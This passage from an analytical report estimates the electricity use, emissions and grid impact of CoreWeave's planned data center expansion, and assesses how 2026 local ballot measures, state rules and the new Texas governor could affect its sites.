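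Power is also scarce, which gives operators good reason to use any spare capacity. Patel and colleagues at Microsoft measured the company's AI clusters and found that training clusters peaked at about 97 percent of the power set aside for them, and inference clusters at about 79 percent. They proposed using the spare power to run more servers. Average use must be lower than these peaks, but an operator that added servers this way could push its average load above 70 percent.

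The average load therefore depends on the type of work. Demand for inference falls at night, when users ask fewer questions, while a training job can run around the clock for weeks. CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee called early 2026 a major turning point for inference in an interview reported in 卜's *算力扩张无止境*. More inference could lower the average load at CoreWeave's sites, although AI agents that work overnight would raise it.

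### Whether the 5 gigawatts includes cooling

CoreWeave's capacity figures may cover only the computers. If so, multiplying the estimate by PUE gives the whole site's electricity use. A PUE of 1.2, the value used in the earlier estimates of GPU numbers, would raise the total from 31 TWh to 37 TWh.

| Average load | 5 GW, whole sites | 5 GW, computers only | 8 GW, whole sites | 8 GW, computers only |
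|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 TWh | 26 TWh | 35 TWh | 42 TWh |
| 70% | 31 TWh | 37 TWh | 49 TWh | 59 TWh |
| 85% | 37 TWh | 45 TWh | 60 TWh | 71 TWh |
| 100% | 44 TWh | 53 TWh | 70 TWh | 84 TWh |

Electricity use depends more on the average load than on whether the 5 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. Raising the load from 50 to 85 percent of capacity increases electricity use by 70 percent, while adding overheads at a PUE of 1.2 increases it by 20 percent.

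CoreWeave may be counting only the computers' power. It describes its Indonesian capacity as IT power, and Bloomberg Law described the January plan as 5 GW of "AI computing capacity", though that may be the journalist's choice of words.

CoreWeave's GPU numbers don't show whether its power figures cover only computing equipment or also include cooling. In testimony to the US Senate's commerce committee, the company reported using 360 MW of active power for more than 250,000 GPUs in December 2024, or about 1.4 kW each. An H100 server is rated at just under 1.3 kW per GPU, so if the fleet had consisted entirely of H100s, the servers would have accounted for about 320 MW. The remaining 40 MW could have gone to storage and networking equipment or to cooling. CoreWeave also had older GPUs that draw less power, which makes the calculation even harder to interpret.

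PUE varies by site. Google reports an average of about 1.09 for its data centers, while operators surveyed by the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, average a little over 1.5. CoreWeave's newer sites should be closer to Google's figure because liquid cooling wastes less energy, but sites in hot places such as Navi Mumbai will need more cooling than sites in Sweden. CoreWeave writes in its annual report that it is collecting PUE data with its landlords, but it gives no average for its fleet.

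### How large 31 terawatt-hours is

The United States used about 4,200 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the EIA. New York City uses about 50 TWh a year. At 70 percent load, CoreWeave's additional 5 GW would use about 60 percent as much electricity as the city, and the full 8 GW would use about as much as the city.

| | Yearly electricity | 31 TWh as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Five 1 GW reactors at 92 percent output | 40 TWh | 76% |
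| New York City | About 50 TWh | 61% |
| US data centers in 2030 (IEA forecast) | About 420 TWh | 7% |
| World data centers in 2030 (IEA forecast) | 945 TWh | 3% |
| United States in 2025 | About 4,200 TWh | 0.7% |

The data center figures come from *Energy and AI*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in April 2025. The IEA expected data centers worldwide to more than double their electricity use from 415 TWh in 2024, and the United States to add more than any other country. In late 2025, the research firm Gartner made a similar global forecast of 980 TWh for 2030.

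Forecasts for the United States alone vary much more. In 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, estimated that data centers would use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity in 2030, or roughly 380 to 710 TWh based on 2025 consumption. The difference between those two figures is more than ten times what CoreWeave's 5 GW would use, so uncertainty about the whole industry matters far more to national planners than whether CoreWeave reaches its target.

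These forecasts depend heavily on how many of the announced projects get built. Developers often ask several utilities for power and then build at only one of the sites. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has found that data centers' highest actual demand averaged about half of what they had requested. CoreWeave's contracted power is firmer than a request to a utility, but adding up every company's announced gigawatts would still greatly overestimate electricity demand.

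### How much would be new American demand

Part of the 5 GW will be abroad. About 28 percent of CoreWeave's contracted power was outside the United States in the third quarter of 2026. If the same share applies to the additional 5 GW, the American sites would account for 3.6 GW and use about 22 TWh a year at 70 percent load, or 0.5 percent of the country's 2025 consumption. A few large foreign deals could easily change that share.

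Other companies would use some of those 22 TWh if CoreWeave didn't, because they would build some of the sites themselves. CoreWeave's landlords could find other tenants while powered shells are scarce, and customers such as Meta and Microsoft could put the same GPUs in their own buildings. If half the capacity would be built anyway, CoreWeave's plan would add about 11 TWh to American demand. Nobody can measure that share, but half is more likely to be too low than too high as long as Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes.

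The IEA and EPRI forecasts of electricity demand cover the whole industry, including companies like CoreWeave, so adding CoreWeave's electricity to their totals would count it twice.

Some of the electricity also replaces power that Bitcoin miners were already using at several of the sites CoreWeave leases. When a landlord replaces 100 MW of mining machines with 100 MW of AI computers, the site's peak demand barely changes, although many miners switch off when electricity is expensive and AI customers generally don't.

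### What supplies the grids where CoreWeave operates

At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had 28 of its 32 data centers in 15 US states, with two in Britain and one each in Sweden and Spain, according to Futuriom's *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside* (2025). It has since expanded to other countries. Its largest sites are on grids with very different power plants. The table gives approximate shares of electricity generation in 2024.

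| Grid | CoreWeave sites there | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | Helios campus | Gas about 45%, wind and solar about 35%, coal about 13% |
| PJM, from New Jersey to Illinois | Lancaster, Kenilworth, Volo | Gas about 45%, nuclear about a third, coal about 15% |
| North Dakota | Ellendale | Coal about 55%, wind about 35% |
| Georgia | Dalton | Gas about 40%, nuclear about a third, coal about 15% |
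| Indonesia | Three sites due in 2028 | Coal more than 60% |
| India | Navi Mumbai, due in 2028 | Coal about 75% |

Nuclear reactors will supply some of CoreWeave's electricity, especially in PJM and Georgia, but gas will probably supply the most. Nearly all of Sweden's electricity, unlike India's, comes from hydropower, nuclear and wind.

CoreWeave discloses little about how much clean power it uses. It says in its annual report that "many" of its data centers draw on renewable energy, but such a data center could still get most of its power from gas. In the sustainability section, it says only that "several" of the sites it leases in the United States and Europe run on non-emitting sources, which also include nuclear power. Neither passage gives a percentage or names the sites.

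The company also buys electricity through power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts with a generator or supplier. These contracts can help developers finance new wind or solar farms, but CoreWeave mentions them only as a way to protect itself from price changes.

CoreWeave's landlords often choose the electricity supply, which limits the company's ability to choose cleaner power. CoreWeave says it now considers emissions when negotiating leases, and expects to be able to contract for more non-emitting power as it controls more of its own sites. That is plausible, but a company in a hurry to open data centers will probably still choose a site with power available now over one with cleaner power in three years.

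### Emissions

American power plants release about 0.35 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on average, so generating 31 TWh a year would release about 11 million metric tons, a little under 1 percent of the emissions from all American power plants. If the 5 GW covered only the computers, and they ran at full load with a PUE of 1.2, the figure would be about 18 million metric tons a year.

The sites in Asia would raise total emissions. Power plants in India and Indonesia release roughly 0.75 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, about twice the American average. If the 600 MW planned there uses typical grid electricity at 70 percent load, it would produce about 2.8 million tons a year, compared with about 1.3 million for the same computers in the United States.

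Averages can mislead, though, because a new data center doesn't draw equally on every power plant. Wind farms and reactors usually produce all they can already, so when demand rises, grid operators mostly turn up gas or coal plants. An efficient gas plant releases about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so generating all 31 TWh from gas would release about 12 million tons. An old coal plant kept open to serve a data center would release more than twice as much for the same energy.

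Over several years, the result depends more on which plants companies build to meet the new demand. Worland (2026) argues in *Clean Energy Has a Lot Riding on the AI Data Center Boom* that fewer data centers would ease the pressure to build fossil fuel plants, but would also deprive newer clean technologies of large customers willing to pay extra for reliable power. Google and Microsoft have signed contracts to buy nuclear and geothermal power at a premium. The argument applies less well to CoreWeave, which has much less money to spend on expensive electricity and has not announced similar deals.

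These figures cover only electricity. They leave out the emissions from making chips, steel and concrete, which companies report as part of Scope 3, the emissions of their suppliers and customers. When CoreWeave published its annual report, it was still measuring its emissions from fuel (Scope 1) and purchased electricity (Scope 2) and had not begun on Scope 3. It wrote that purchased electricity made up a large portion of its emissions but gave no total, so outsiders can't check this estimate against the company's numbers.

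### Why one large site is hard to serve

Using 31 TWh a year means an average load of 3.5 GW, on a US grid that carries about 480 GW on average. If that load were spread evenly over the country, utilities could supply it without much trouble in most hours. CoreWeave's load is harder to supply because it arrives in blocks of hundreds of megawatts, each connected to one or two substations.

CoreWeave has leased 400 MW of data center capacity in Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of about 1,100 people. At full load, that capacity would use as much electricity as about 320,000 average American households, nearly as many as there are in the state. A wind farm in Texas or a spare gas plant in Ohio can help supply Ellendale only if the transmission lines between them have spare capacity.

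The utility also has to build for the highest load, even if the average is only 70 percent of it. Lines and transformers overheat if they carry too much power, and the utility must keep supplying customers if a line or transformer fails. A 400 MW site may therefore need two routes that can each carry 400 MW. A data center that runs day and night needs its full share of power even on the hottest afternoon of the year, while an electric car owner can wait to charge until night, when the same equipment has spare capacity.

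A utility benefits from a steady load because it can sell more electricity over each line than it could to customers who use power for only a few hours a day. But AI data centers are less steady from second to second than their yearly averages suggest. During a large training job, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. Meta's engineers reported that these pauses changed the power use of the data center training Llama 3 by tens of megawatts. Batteries and software can smooth out the swings, but the operator has to plan for them.

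A sudden disconnection can be worse for the grid than a swing. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup supplies. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand in seconds, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards. Operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. A single CoreWeave campus could eventually account for much of a loss that size.

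### What flexible operation could change

A grid must be large enough to meet demand in its few busiest hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. Data centers that reduce their load at peak times could use that capacity without waiting for as many new power plants.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much constant new load each of 22 regions, which together cover most of American electricity demand, could take without exceeding its highest past peak. The total was 76 GW, about fifteen times CoreWeave's 5 GW, if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity in cuts averaging just under two hours. The estimate covers power plants but not the limits of individual lines, so it is of little use for a site whose substation is full.

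Tests suggest that AI computers can make such cuts. In Phoenix in May 2025, the software company Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 Nvidia GPUs by 25 percent for three hours during a period of high electricity demand. Colangelo and colleagues describe the method in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025). The software sorted jobs by how much delay their owners would accept, then slowed or paused the flexible ones while urgent jobs continued at normal speed.

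Emerald AI ran another test in London in December 2025 with Britain's National Grid and the neocloud Nebius. A cluster of 96 newer GPUs responded to more than 200 simulated grid events and cut its power use by up to 40 percent while priority jobs kept running. Both tests were tiny, however. The Phoenix cluster drew roughly 0.3 MW, about a thousandth as much as a 300 MW campus. Its operators had also chosen a job mix that included flexible jobs.

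If CoreWeave cut its electricity use, it would lose computing. A gigawatt that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $1,140 per megawatt-hour of capacity, more than twenty times a typical wholesale electricity price, so no ordinary saving on the power bill would justify switching off GPUs.

Giving up some electricity could easily be worthwhile if it got a site connected to the grid earlier. A 100 MW site that gave up 0.25 percent of its full-load electricity would lose about 2,200 MWh and $2.5 million of revenue a year, while opening one month sooner would bring in more than $80 million. CoreWeave would gain even if it had to compensate customers at several times the price they pay for computing.

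Customers would still have to agree, because they have reserved the GPUs and may have their own deadlines. Training jobs are usually easier to slow, since an engineer can save the model's progress and resume later. A customer serving millions of users is less able to wait, though it may be able to send some requests to another region. CoreWeave could avoid the interruption by running on batteries for an hour or two, but it would have to pay for the batteries and recharge them after demand fell.

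## Could local opposition and new laws stop the sites?

Local opposition and new laws are unlikely to stop the sites for which CoreWeave already has contracts and permits. They could delay later sites, and at the end of September 2026 CoreWeave had yet to secure about 3.4 GW of its 8 GW goal. Voters mainly complain that data centers raise electricity bills, which a new site can do unless it pays for the power plants and lines it needs.

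### Restrictions in 2026

By August 2026, 18 states had significantly restricted data center building or were considering doing so, Gerut reported. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued the first statewide moratorium, a temporary ban on new hyperscale data centers, according to Mesa (2026) in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports this count from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the same result.

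Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them, so not all 40 results against data centers were bans.

| What voters decided | Measures | States |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centers | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Banned some, usually large ones | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Paused building for six months | 3 | Maine |
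| Required zoning, a public vote or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Rejected new sites or terms for a project | 6 | Ohio, Nevada |
| Gave a non-binding opinion against data centers | 9 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |

Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 MW. CoreWeave's active data centers averaged about 29 MW in mid-2026, so even an average one would be over that limit.

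The ballot results had little effect on CoreWeave's best-known American sites. None of the measures counted were in Texas, Georgia or Pennsylvania, and those in Illinois and New Jersey were non-binding. In North Dakota, voters in Harwood rejected an extra review of new developments, and Mandan was due to vote on a ban in December.

A governor can affect far more land than a town can. Democrats who favor data-center limits won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026). Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, supports pausing new projects for one to six months or longer.

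A national ban looks much less likely. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Morgan Stanley expected the federal government to keep supporting construction and saw the combined effect of local decisions as the main constraint. Democrats have since won Congress, which will consider energy permits and who should pay for the grid, according to *AI infrastructure investing hinges on power as new Congress arrives* (Greenberg, 2026).

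### How a data center changes other people's bills

Concerns about electricity rates, water and jobs cross party lines, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Whether a data center raises rates depends on what the utility has to build for it and who pays for that construction.

An electricity bill covers the cost of fuel, which rises with use, and the largely fixed cost of lines, substations and power plants. A large new customer can help pay the existing fixed costs or force the utility to take on new ones.

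In a simplified example where every customer pays the same rate, a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh. Fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household using 10,000 kWh a year pays $1,000 toward them. A 300 MW data center then connects and uses another 1.84 TWh a year at 70 percent load.

| What happens | Total fixed cost | Cost per kWh | Household's yearly share |
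|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1 billion | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| The grid has room, and upgrades cost $20 million a year | $1.02 billion | 8.6 cents | $860 |
| New lines and plants cost $300 million a year | $1.3 billion | 11 cents | $1,100 |
| The utility builds them, but the data center never opens | $1.3 billion | 13 cents | $1,300 |

At the old rate, the data center would contribute $184 million a year. Other customers gain if serving it costs less than that and lose if it costs more. Real utilities charge large users less per kilowatt-hour than households, partly because large users receive power at high voltage, so the break-even cost is usually below $184 million.

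A data center can also raise bills by competing for scarce power, even if it pays for its own connection. PJM, the grid operator for the region that includes CoreWeave's sites in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Illinois, holds auctions to choose which power plants it will pay to be available in a future year. It pays every plant it chooses in an area the same price. When PJM expects more demand, it may have to accept a more expensive plant, which raises the price it pays all the others.

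PJM's main auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year and $333 for the year starting in June 2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion, nearly half the cost of the auctions for the three years starting in June 2025, to existing and expected data centers. Spread evenly over the roughly 800 TWh that PJM's customers use each year, that cost comes to just under 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $100 a year for a typical household.

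But when researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared states across the country between 2019 and 2024, they found that average electricity prices tended to fall, after inflation, where demand grew fastest. North Dakota, where CoreWeave rents the Ellendale campus, was one of the clearest examples.

Both findings can be right. Many grids had spare capacity before 2024, so new customers mostly shared existing costs. PJM's auctions cover later years, when power plants were scarcer. The PJM figures are the better guide to the effect of new sites in regions short of capacity, and the state comparison is a fair guide to regions that still have some to spare. Neither measures the effect of CoreWeave's own sites.

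### Rules that make large users pay

A large-load tariff sets prices and conditions for customers that need a lot of power. It usually includes a long contract, a minimum monthly payment, a deposit and a fee for leaving early. These terms protect households from the last case in the table, where the utility builds for a data center that never opens.

AEP Ohio, a utility serving much of the state, introduced a strict version in 2025. New data centers larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for power fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after the rules took effect. Many of the abandoned requests were probably speculative, so Ohio probably lost less than 17 GW of real projects.

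A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, covers new electricity users of 75 MW or more. They must pay for studies of their grid connection, show that they control the site and disclose any similar requests they have made elsewhere. During a grid emergency, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can order many of the newer users to cut their use. ERCOT has begun to study connection requests in groups, but BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) found no evidence yet that this helps.

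In October 2025, the federal Energy Department proposed that users above 20 MW pay the full cost of the upgrades needed to connect them to the high-voltage grid. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity trade between states, to write the rules. States would still set the rates that households pay.

| CoreWeave site | State rules and politics | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
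| Helios, Texas | Senate Bill 6; governor-elect wants a moratorium on new permits | Small for the 800 MW already leased, larger for any expansion |
| Dalton, Georgia | Governor-elect supports a pause; a 2025 rule lets Georgia Power charge users above 100 MW for their full costs | Depends on remaining permits; Dalton has a city-owned utility, so the Georgia Power rule may not apply |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | State regulator proposed a model large-load tariff in November 2025 | Higher deposits or minimum payments if the local utility adopts it |
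| Ellendale, North Dakota | Voters in another town rejected extra reviews | Little so far |

CoreWeave can probably afford such charges. At $38 billion per gigawatt, equipment for a 300 MW site costs about $11.4 billion. Grid upgrades costing $200 million would add less than 2 percent. If CoreWeave also paid for a new 300 MW gas plant, at roughly $2,500 per kilowatt, the added cost would rise to about $950 million, or 8 percent. That is significant, but a site of this size brings in about $250 million a month, so CoreWeave would lose about as much revenue from a four-month delay.

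On-site gas plants can shorten the wait for power, but they may attract new complaints about pollution. BloombergNEF estimates that running all the gas plants announced for American data center sites would add emissions equal to 10 percent of the US power sector's 2025 total.

### CoreWeave and the new governor of Texas

Texas matters most to CoreWeave among the states with a newly elected critic of data centers. The company has leased 800 MW at Galaxy's Helios campus there, about half of the more than 1.6 GW that ERCOT has approved for the site. The 800 MW is 11 to 17 percent of CoreWeave's contracted power, depending on whether the company's total counts power for computers alone or for whole sites.

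The outgoing Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had tightened the rules before the election. In August he ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections and paused approvals for large new ones to power up. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. The agency had resumed normal reviews by 16 November, less than two weeks after he lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa.

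Hinojosa campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data center approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. She complained that the industry was draining the state's water and power without giving Texans a say. She wants laws that would require developers to show that households won't pay more for power or water, and that would give communities a say in where data centers go.

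Intrator wrote to the Texas governor-elect on 7 November, four days after the election. He offered to work with her team to finish projects that already had permits and set lasting standards for new ones, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave writes to Texas governor-elect on data centres*. Carl Holshouser, CoreWeave's head of government affairs, added that families should not pay for new power lines and plants, and that new sites should protect local water.

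Holshouser also said Hinojosa had made clear that permitted projects could be completed. Constantin could not find any such statement from Hinojosa. But Mesa reported that she told a local television station before the election that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits", which fits CoreWeave's reading fairly well.

Even so, a developer with a building permit might still need an air permit for backup generators or permission to draw power. Abbott's August order affected permission to draw power, which comes after most of the money has been spent on the building. If Hinojosa pauses only new construction permits, the capacity CoreWeave has leased at Helios should be largely safe. If she also holds up approvals to switch on new halls, CoreWeave could have equipment it can't yet power, as it did in 2025.

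Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She can replace Abbott's orders at once and choose who chairs the utility commission and the environmental agency. New laws will take longer, since most bills passed in the spring would not take effect until 1 September. ERCOT planned to publish its audit findings on 10 December.

The most expensive legal change for CoreWeave could be the repeal of Texas's sales tax exemption for large data centers. The exemption covers eligible purchases for qualifying sites for up to 20 years, and 23 state senators from both parties support a bill to repeal it. The state rate is 6.25 percent, so losing the exemption could add as much as $2.4 billion to the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt. In the earlier example of a five-year contract at $12 billion a year, about $2.5 billion was left after interest. A tax that large would take nearly all of it unless CoreWeave raised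 its prices or built elsewhere. If lawmakers repeal the exemption, they could still let existing projects keep it.

### Disputes closer to the sites

In Lancaster, residents raised concerns about noise, water and electricity after CoreWeave announced its plans in July 2025. CoreWeave's case rested mainly on investment and jobs. It forecast about 600 construction jobs and 70 permanent ones at first, rising to as many as 175. Even with 175 permanent jobs, the $6 billion project would create only one for every $34 million spent, so residents had reason to ask for more than jobs.

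In late 2025 the city negotiated a community benefits agreement with the site's developers, a contract in which a developer accepts conditions and pays the community. This is close to the approach Intrator recommends. It also gives a city more control than a promise in a press release, because the city can enforce a contract.

CoreWeave's lenders seem fairly comfortable with the political risk in Georgia. Demand for its December loan, which is secured partly by the agreement for the Dalton site, was strong a month after Bottoms won. Meta's contract was probably the main attraction, but Meta owes nothing for computing that CoreWeave doesn't deliver, so a serious threat to the site would have made that contract less valuable.

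### Will restrictions only move the sites?

In August, Intrator argued that restrictions would affect where companies build data centers but would not reduce demand for them. He also said companies should offer local communities benefits, such as paying for grid upgrades. Speaking about CoreWeave's current progress and guidance, he told analysts, "None of those numbers will be impacted by the regulatory pushback as of today," as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). His statement is weaker evidence about sites the company hasn't chosen yet.

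He was just as confident after the election. On the November results call he said CoreWeave did not "anticipate any impact from the seismic regulatory shift that's occurred". He added that the company must take local communities into account as it builds, EconoTimes reported.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management judged after the vote that doubts about permits, electricity supply and funding weighed most on projects planned for 2028 and later. JPMorgan analysts took a similar view in a research note of 4 November, according to 中金在线's *摩根大通：美国数据中心建设或放缓 风险料从2028年起显现* (2026). They expected little change to spending in 2027 because most of that year's projects already had financing and had started construction. They thought some projects due to receive power in 2028 and 2029 could be late or, in extreme cases, cancelled.

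The note also identified Texas as a particular concern. The state has about 78 percent of the planned capacity at the listed, riskier developers JPMorgan follows, mainly at Cipher and Galaxy. Galaxy is CoreWeave's landlord at Helios, so a long pause could remove one of CoreWeave's easier places to expand.

CoreWeave's own schedule makes the 2028 date important. The table divides its 8 GW goal by when it signed the contracts.

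| Part of the 8 GW goal | Capacity | Likely opening | Exposure to new US restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted by the end of 2025 | 3.1 GW | Virtually all by the end of 2027 | Low |
| Indonesia and India | 0.6 GW | From 2028 | None |
| Other capacity added in 2026 | 0.9 GW | Mostly 2028 or later | Depends on location and permits |
| Not yet contracted at the end of September 2026 | 3.4 GW | Mostly mid-2028 or later | Highest |

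About 4.9 GW, or 61 percent of the goal, is therefore likely to open in the period that worries J.P. Morgan. If 28 percent of the uncontracted capacity is outside the United States, the same share as in CoreWeave's contracts so far, about 2.4 GW of it will be in the country. Adding the 0.9 GW from 2026 gives at most 3.3 GW exposed to new US restrictions, or about 40 percent of the goal.

Most of that capacity could still move. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN estimate that a quarter of the country's planned AI construction was in Texas. If the same share applies to CoreWeave's uncontracted American capacity, a complete ban on new Texas sites would affect about 0.6 GW. JPMorgan expects Louisiana and North Dakota to attract more projects, and CoreWeave already has a landlord with a large campus in North Dakota.

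Moving takes time, though, because a new location needs its own land, permits and grid connection. If restrictions stopped CoreWeave from signing any new contracts for six months, it would then have to sign about 1.9 GW a year, instead of 1.5 GW, to meet a deadline at the end of 2030. The higher rate is roughly its pace in the first nine months of 2026. A deadline at the start of 2030 would require about 4.5 GW a year, more than twice that pace.

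Intrator's argument is convincing for the next year or so and for restrictions in a few states. It is weaker if many states act together, because developers would all look for land in the remaining places. Those places could then run short of grid capacity, and their residents might object too. Developers also face shortages of skilled workers and equipment, as Martucci (2026) noted in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, so a project delayed over permits could lose its place in the queue for a contractor or transformer.

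Restrictions could also help CoreWeave. JPMorgan expects slower construction would keep computing scarce for longer and make fully permitted sites more valuable. CoreWeave could then charge more for its existing capacity, even as it struggled to add the rest.
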